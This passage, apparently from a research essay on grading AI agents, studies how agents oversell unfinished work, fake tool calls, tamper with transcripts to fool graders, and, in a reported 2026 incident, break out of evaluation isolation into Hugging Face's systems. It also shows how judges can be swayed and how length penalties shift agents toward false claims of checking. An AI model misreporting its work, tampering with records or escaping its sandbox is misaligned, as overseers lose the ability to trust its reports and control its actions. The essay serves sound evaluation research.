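The numbers are better evidence that agents oversell their work than that they optimise for the appearance of success. Agents oversold unfinished reviews in four cases out of five, and the planted defects show that the gaps had consequences. But "optimise" implies that the appearance of success steers the agent, and a high rate of overselling doesn't establish that. The same rate could come from poor bookkeeping or from a habit formed on easy tasks. Greenblatt's account also has to explain why, on the same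 tasks, Opus 5 admitted the gap in 41% of its incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6-luna in only 4%. Differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI grade their models during training could produce that, but so could many other differences between the two. The belief experiments support Greenblatt's account better, because in them the agent's behaviour changed with its belief about what would be rewarded.

METR investigated a more extreme case from 2026, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues report that these agents expected the evaluation's scorer to inspect their trajectories and tried out ways of tampering with the transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

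These agents were adjusting the record to suit a grader they expected to read it, so this was performance in the full sense. That doesn't mean grades had taught them to do it, and an agent trying to break into a scoring system is very different from one that looks up an order five times more than it needs to. But the incident does show that comparing an agent's report with its tool calls reveals overclaims only if the agent can't write to the record of those calls.

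## What reduces the bias, and at what cost

A grader that doesn't read the agent's transcript can't reward padding in it, and the agent can't fool the grader by tampering with it. Graders that do read the transcript need another way to distinguish useful work from work that only looks useful.

### Grading the result

An outcome check gives A and B the same mark and fails C. There is little reason to use anything else when every requirement is visible in the final state and writing the check is practical.

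Many requirements don't show up in the final state. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* used human-labelled grading criteria for 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent. Of the 2,586 criteria, 411 concerned the process, such as whether the agent had consulted the right account before reporting a total. Many of these actions leave nothing behind in the environment. When the paper's judge could see only the final state, its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81, the largest loss of any change tested. Some runs in that test had planted faults, so the loss might be smaller on ordinary runs. An agent at the refund desk could skip the eligibility check, pay a customer who happens to be entitled to the money, and get full marks from such a judge.

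An outcome check can also be too weak to catch a wrong result. One benchmark task asks for a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the matching eigenvector. The official check passed one agent's program, but the verification system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program returned a wrong vector. The official correctness tests always used the same matrix for each size, and the speed test discarded the answers without checking them.

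The paper calls this reward hacking. That term may be too strong, because the failing matrix had entries near 10²³ alongside entries below 1, and the agent may not have thought such extremes mattered. But the agent submitted the program with the flaw still in it after its own stress test had reported a failure on a small matrix. A grader who read the record could have lowered the score for that failed test, which an outcome check doesn't take into account.

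### Tying credit to evidence

When code can't check a requirement, a grader can break the task into yes-or-no criteria, known as a rubric, and demand evidence for each. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* introduces a system called Sauron that works in five steps:

1. A small model groups the criteria that probably need the same evidence. It also writes a summary of the run, which later steps can use for orientation but not as evidence.
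2. For each group, an investigator model searches the final environment and the record, using queries that return short extracts.
3. The investigator submits each finding as a claim with a pointer to its source, such as a ledger entry.
4. A separate verifier fetches that source. A program compares exact values. For claims that need interpretation, a model that sees only the claim and the cited text decides whether the text supports it.
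5. The investigator proposes a verdict, and the system accepts it only if verified claims support it. Any criterion still undecided when the budget runs out counts as unmet.

In one example, the agent told the user that it had updated a spending report. The saved report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved gave $1,832.48. Sauron compared the two totals and marked the criterion requiring them to match as unmet.

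With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 at finding unmet criteria. Gandalf, a judge that inspects the environment but not the record, scored 0.92, and a judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65. Sauron cost about $3 per run, Gandalf about $4, and the response-only judge $0.76.

A further test used 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one with a planted fault. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. The response-only judge did much better once it received the whole record, but still caught only 84% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. In some pairs, the planted fault was an action that silently failed to change the environment, and Sauron caught all of these without a false alarm. Two other judges that had the whole record flagged the clean runs slightly more often than the faulty ones,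 probably because they didn't compare the agent's actions with the final state.

Most of Sauron's accuracy comes from finding the right evidence. Removing step 4, which double-checks claims about that evidence, lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Step 4 may matter more in training, where an agent has thousands of attempts at finding a claim that the judge will wrongly accept. But *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* leaves training on Sauron's verdicts to future work and warns that an agent could still write text that sways the models inside the system.

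Suppose the refund desk's rubric has three criteria: the customer received $40, the agent checked eligibility before paying, and the agent's report matches the ledger. A, B and D meet all three and C does not, so B gets no credit for its lookups. If the rubric also included a criterion for verifying the refund thoroughly, the investigator could cite five real lookups in B's favour, and each citation would pass. Sauron can confirm that work took place, but the rubric determines whether useless work gets credit.

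*Agent-as-a-Verifier* does more to keep the agent's account from influencing the standard it is judged by. One model turns the run into a set of claims before any checking begins. Another writes the conditions for accepting the result using only the task and the starting state, so C's message can't change what counts as a completed refund. A critic then looks for cases where those conditions would pass bad work or reject good work. Separate models propose a test for each condition, run it and review the findings. An ordinary program then combines the reviewed findings into a verdict. If all the evidence for the final result comes from the agent's record and none from the environment, the verdict is "unverified".

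The main ranking rule ignores the agent's intermediate claims, so A and B would tie. But when every attempt at a task is unverified, the paper's ranking depends on the fraction of the agent's claims that the system verified. An agent could then rank higher by adding true claims that are easy to confirm, such as "I looked up the order again".

The evaluation used command-line tasks with five recorded attempts each, and 36 of the tasks had both passing and failing attempts. The system ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of the 36. A judge that scored the attempts using the same model did so on 24, and the best published version of that judge, which used a different model, did so on about 28. The figure of 30 may be too high, because a passing attempt that tied for first place with a failing one counted as a success.

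One failure shows how hard it is for a grader to avoid relying on the agent's own account. The agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. The grading system confirmed the answer by comparing it with the agent's own ranking, which was wrong, so the comparison could not catch the error. When a stronger model filled every role, the system declined to verify the same answer.

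Certifying a run took tens of minutes, while producing it took about three. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* also reports results from a setup in which the system sent any failed checks to a working agent, which could then fix its work. The agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. The unaided agent didn't get the same extra computation, so part of the gain may have come from working longer.

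### How reliable judges are with a rubric

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 criteria with human labels. Each time, the judge saw a research report or a coding agent's full record and decided whether it met one criterion. The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens. These are some of the scores for coding, where 50 is the level of random guessing:

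| Judge | All coding criteria | Criteria about tool use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.3 | 59.2 |

Peng and colleagues scored human annotators against the final labels, and the annotators averaged 90.5 on the coding criteria, so the best judge came close to a typical annotator. But several judges did much worse on tool use, which a grader has to understand to tell B's lookups from D's.

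The judges sometimes accepted partial fulfilment of a criterion. They also added requirements that it didn't contain, such as unrequested reasoning. Such additions can bring effort bias back even with a careful rubric, since a judge that expects reasoning may mark A down for being brief. To prevent this, Sauron's instructions tell the investigator not to insist on a particular method when the criterion specifies only an outcome.

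Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict improved accuracy, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes. Peng and colleagues point out that voting can't correct an error that a judge makes consistently. If a judge slightly prefers padded runs, voting could make that preference more consistent. For example, a judge that picks the padded run 60% of the time would pick it in about 68% of five-vote majorities.

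Some criteria are hard even for a judge that can open the agent's files. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared judges on 2,464 criteria for investment-banking tasks, with labels from practising bankers. Their judge, Gandalf, which can open the files, was wrong on 9.2% of the criteria, compared with 11.1% for a judge that read the whole record but couldn't open the files. When a criterion required tracing a value from one part of the agent's work to another, every judge was wrong at least 14% of the time. A grader needs to do the same kind of tracing to tell whether an agent compared a payment with the right order.

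Reading the full record can also be expensive. With GPT-5.4, the record-reading judge cost $189 on a single task because it reread the record for each criterion, and Dücker and colleagues stopped the test. Gandalf graded all 24 tasks with the same model for about $49.

Grading several criteria together saves money, but its effect on accuracy depends on the judge. Peng and colleagues tested judges that read the whole record at once, and every model became less accurate on coding once a call contained four or five criteria. Gandalf, a judge that looks up what it needs, did slightly better with 16 criteria per session than with 4, at about a third of the cost.

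### Giving the judge tools

A judge that can query the database can check the agent's report instead of relying on it. But it may still abandon a correct conclusion when shown a contrary opinion.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges the agent's full record and tools for inspecting the finished environment or checking claims online. Each judge graded every run three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge then graded the run three more times with an added note that said, without evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. Across five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had originally got right.

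In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, both with and without the note, but still failed the run when it had the note. Brown and colleagues had a panel of models classify the harmful changes. In 67% and 75% of those changes, the two Claude judges similarly reached the right conclusion and then deferred. The smaller open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early.

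The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often on runs they had investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling these judges to investigate more won't fix the problem. They may be right, but difficult runs probably take longer to investigate and also leave more room for doubt, so the correlation doesn't show that investigating made the judges more suggestible.

The note expressed an opinion about the result, so the experiment doesn't measure effort bias. It does show that finding the right evidence isn't enough if the judge gives too much weight to something else. In run C, a judge might query the ledger, find no refund and still give weight to the words "verified and processed". But the agent's own words may have less influence than an expert's. When Brown and colleagues placed the note in the middle of the record as if the agent had written it, the effect was about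 half as large.

They also tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note changed some wrong verdicts to right ones too, so each remedy had to be judged on both counts:

| Remedy | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Citing evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
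| Second model pass that audits failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

Brown and colleagues stress that the most protective remedies also removed most of the helpful corrections. The one-line warning still looks worthwhile for a reasonably accurate judge. At these rates, a judge that is right on 80 of 100 runs and receives a contrary note on every run would lose about 14 right verdicts and correct 6 wrong ones without the warning. With the warning, it would lose 4 and correct about 2. Any judge that is right more than about 58% of the time would end up with more right verdicts with the warning than without it. However, the warning was written with this kind of note in mind, so it may be less effective against other influences.

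Making the judge cite evidence barely reduced the bias. Sauron also fetches each cited source again and has a separate model interpret it, which none of the four remedies did.

### Penalising length or training it out

The easiest remedy is to subtract points for each token or tool call. A penalty of 0.05 per call would exactly cancel B's advantage under the hypothetical grader that adds 0.05 per call. In practice, nobody knows the size of the bias that precisely, and it may differ between types of call.

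Counterfactual training data changes the reward model instead. The developer builds pairs with the same content but different lengths, to train the model not to score length alone, and pairs with the same length but different content, to train it to keep responding to content. For agents, A and B could form a same-content pair, with a tie as the correct answer. A and an equally long run that refunds the wrong amount could form a same-length pair.

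The new pairs have to outweigh the old preference. If people chose B over A in 60% of comparisons, B's score would be 0.41 points higher, as in the earlier example. Adding an equal number of tied comparisons lowers the rate to 55% and the gap to 0.20. Adding nine times as many ties as original comparisons lowers them to 51% and 0.04. Someone also has to be sure that the extra steps are useless. If the developer cut D's re-read from a set of runs and labelled the two versions as ties, the reward model would learn to ignore a useful check.

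Both remedies can shift the agent from one kind of display to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of a reward model minus a length penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

They set the length penalty, λ, to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated the training four times at each setting. With λ at 4, a 200-token answer loses 8 points. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the chatbot express more confidence and get fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. The penalty caused these changes, since training without it changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

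Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Part of the cause may be simpler, since caveats add words and a chatbot under pressure to be brief may drop them. Either way, the penalty would have looked like a success if only length had been measured.

Their theory uses a standard formula for the best policy when training rewards high scores but also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour:

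share of a behaviour after training ∝ original share × e^(score ÷ β)

A smaller β lets the scores change the agent more. Suppose the refund agent originally chooses equally often among A, B and a version of A that falsely adds "I double-checked the amount". The grader gives B an extra 0.25 points and the false claim an extra 0.15, and β is 0.1. These are the shares after training:

| Behaviour | Both biases present | Bias towards extra calls removed |
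|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 15% |
| B, with repeated lookups | 69% | 15% |
| A with a false claim of checking | 25% | 69% |

The correction fully removed the bias it targeted, but the agent now makes a false claim in 69% of its runs. A false claim is worse than padding, so the developer would have been better off not correcting the grader.

A test on a fixed set of runs could easily miss this. It would show that the grader no longer rewards extra calls, and the grader's accuracy might even improve. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They examined 30 published papers on correcting such biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to tell the difference.

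They recommend testing a correction by the answers it leads to, either by training a model on the corrected scores or by using them to pick the best of many attempts. The tester should use at least two starting models and report changes in accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For agents, it would make sense to count overclaims and uncaught errors too. This test takes much more compute, because the developer has to run the optimisation to find out whether the correction worked.

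### Paying for tool use only when the answer is right

Developers can encourage an agent to use its tools by rewarding tool calls only in runs that succeed. *OpenReward* (2025) used such a condition to train a grader that searches for evidence before judging other models' answers. The grader searched excessively without the condition, and too little when only its final verdict earned a reward.

If the invented grader at the refund desk adds 0.05 per call only when the refund goes through, C's score falls from 0.40 to 0, the same as that of an agent that admits failure after one lookup. B still scores 1.40 and A still scores 1.15, so in a group where every run succeeds, the condition changes nothing and training pushes the agent towards B as strongly as before.

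Rewarding only useful tool calls, as Ma, Yang and colleagues did with their reward model, is more precise, but a person or another model has to judge which calls are useful.

### Paying for what a check could change

Penalising visible work can remove useful checks along with padding. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong amount in 4% of runs, and comparing the payment with the order would lead it to fix 90% of those mistakes. If a success is worth 1 point, the comparison adds 0.036 points on average. A penalty of 0.05 per call is larger than that benefit, so the agent would learn to stop checking. Without its re-read, D would leave the customer $10 short. A penalty of 0.01 would discourage repeated lookups but keep the comparison. A flat penalty therefore has to be smaller than the benefit of the least valuable check worth keeping, and the developer may not know how large that benefit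 is.

The alternative is to plant errors and see which checks catch them. The developer could change the payment in a copy of the environment to $30, let the agent continue and record whether it noticed. This table shows how much each extra step would change the average score, including any successes it rescued. The last column pays 0.05 points multiplied by the share of planted errors that the step catches:

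| Extra step after the payment | Planted errors caught | Bonus of 0.05 per call | Penalty of 0.05 per call | Bonus for errors it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order again without comparing | 0% | +0.050 | −0.050 | 0 |
| Comparing the payment with the agent's own note | 0% | +0.050 | −0.050 | 0 |
| Comparing the payment with the order | 90% | +0.086 | −0.014 | +0.081 |

Only the last method encourages the useful check without also rewarding the useless ones. It gives the agent a signal even on runs where it made no mistake, whereas grading the outcome alone would reward the useful check only in the rare runs where it fixed something.

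The reward for a check should depend on the errors it could catch, whether or not it caught any. Rewarding actual repairs would rank D above A, as two of Arena's leaderboard signals would have done, and could teach an agent to make small mistakes so that it could fix them.

The training method in *Proof-of-Use* applies a related idea to search. At the refund desk, the developer would have to copy the environment and rerun part of each task. The agent might also learn to catch only the kinds of error the developer plants. If every planted error were a wrong amount, the agent would have no reason to check that the money went to the right customer.
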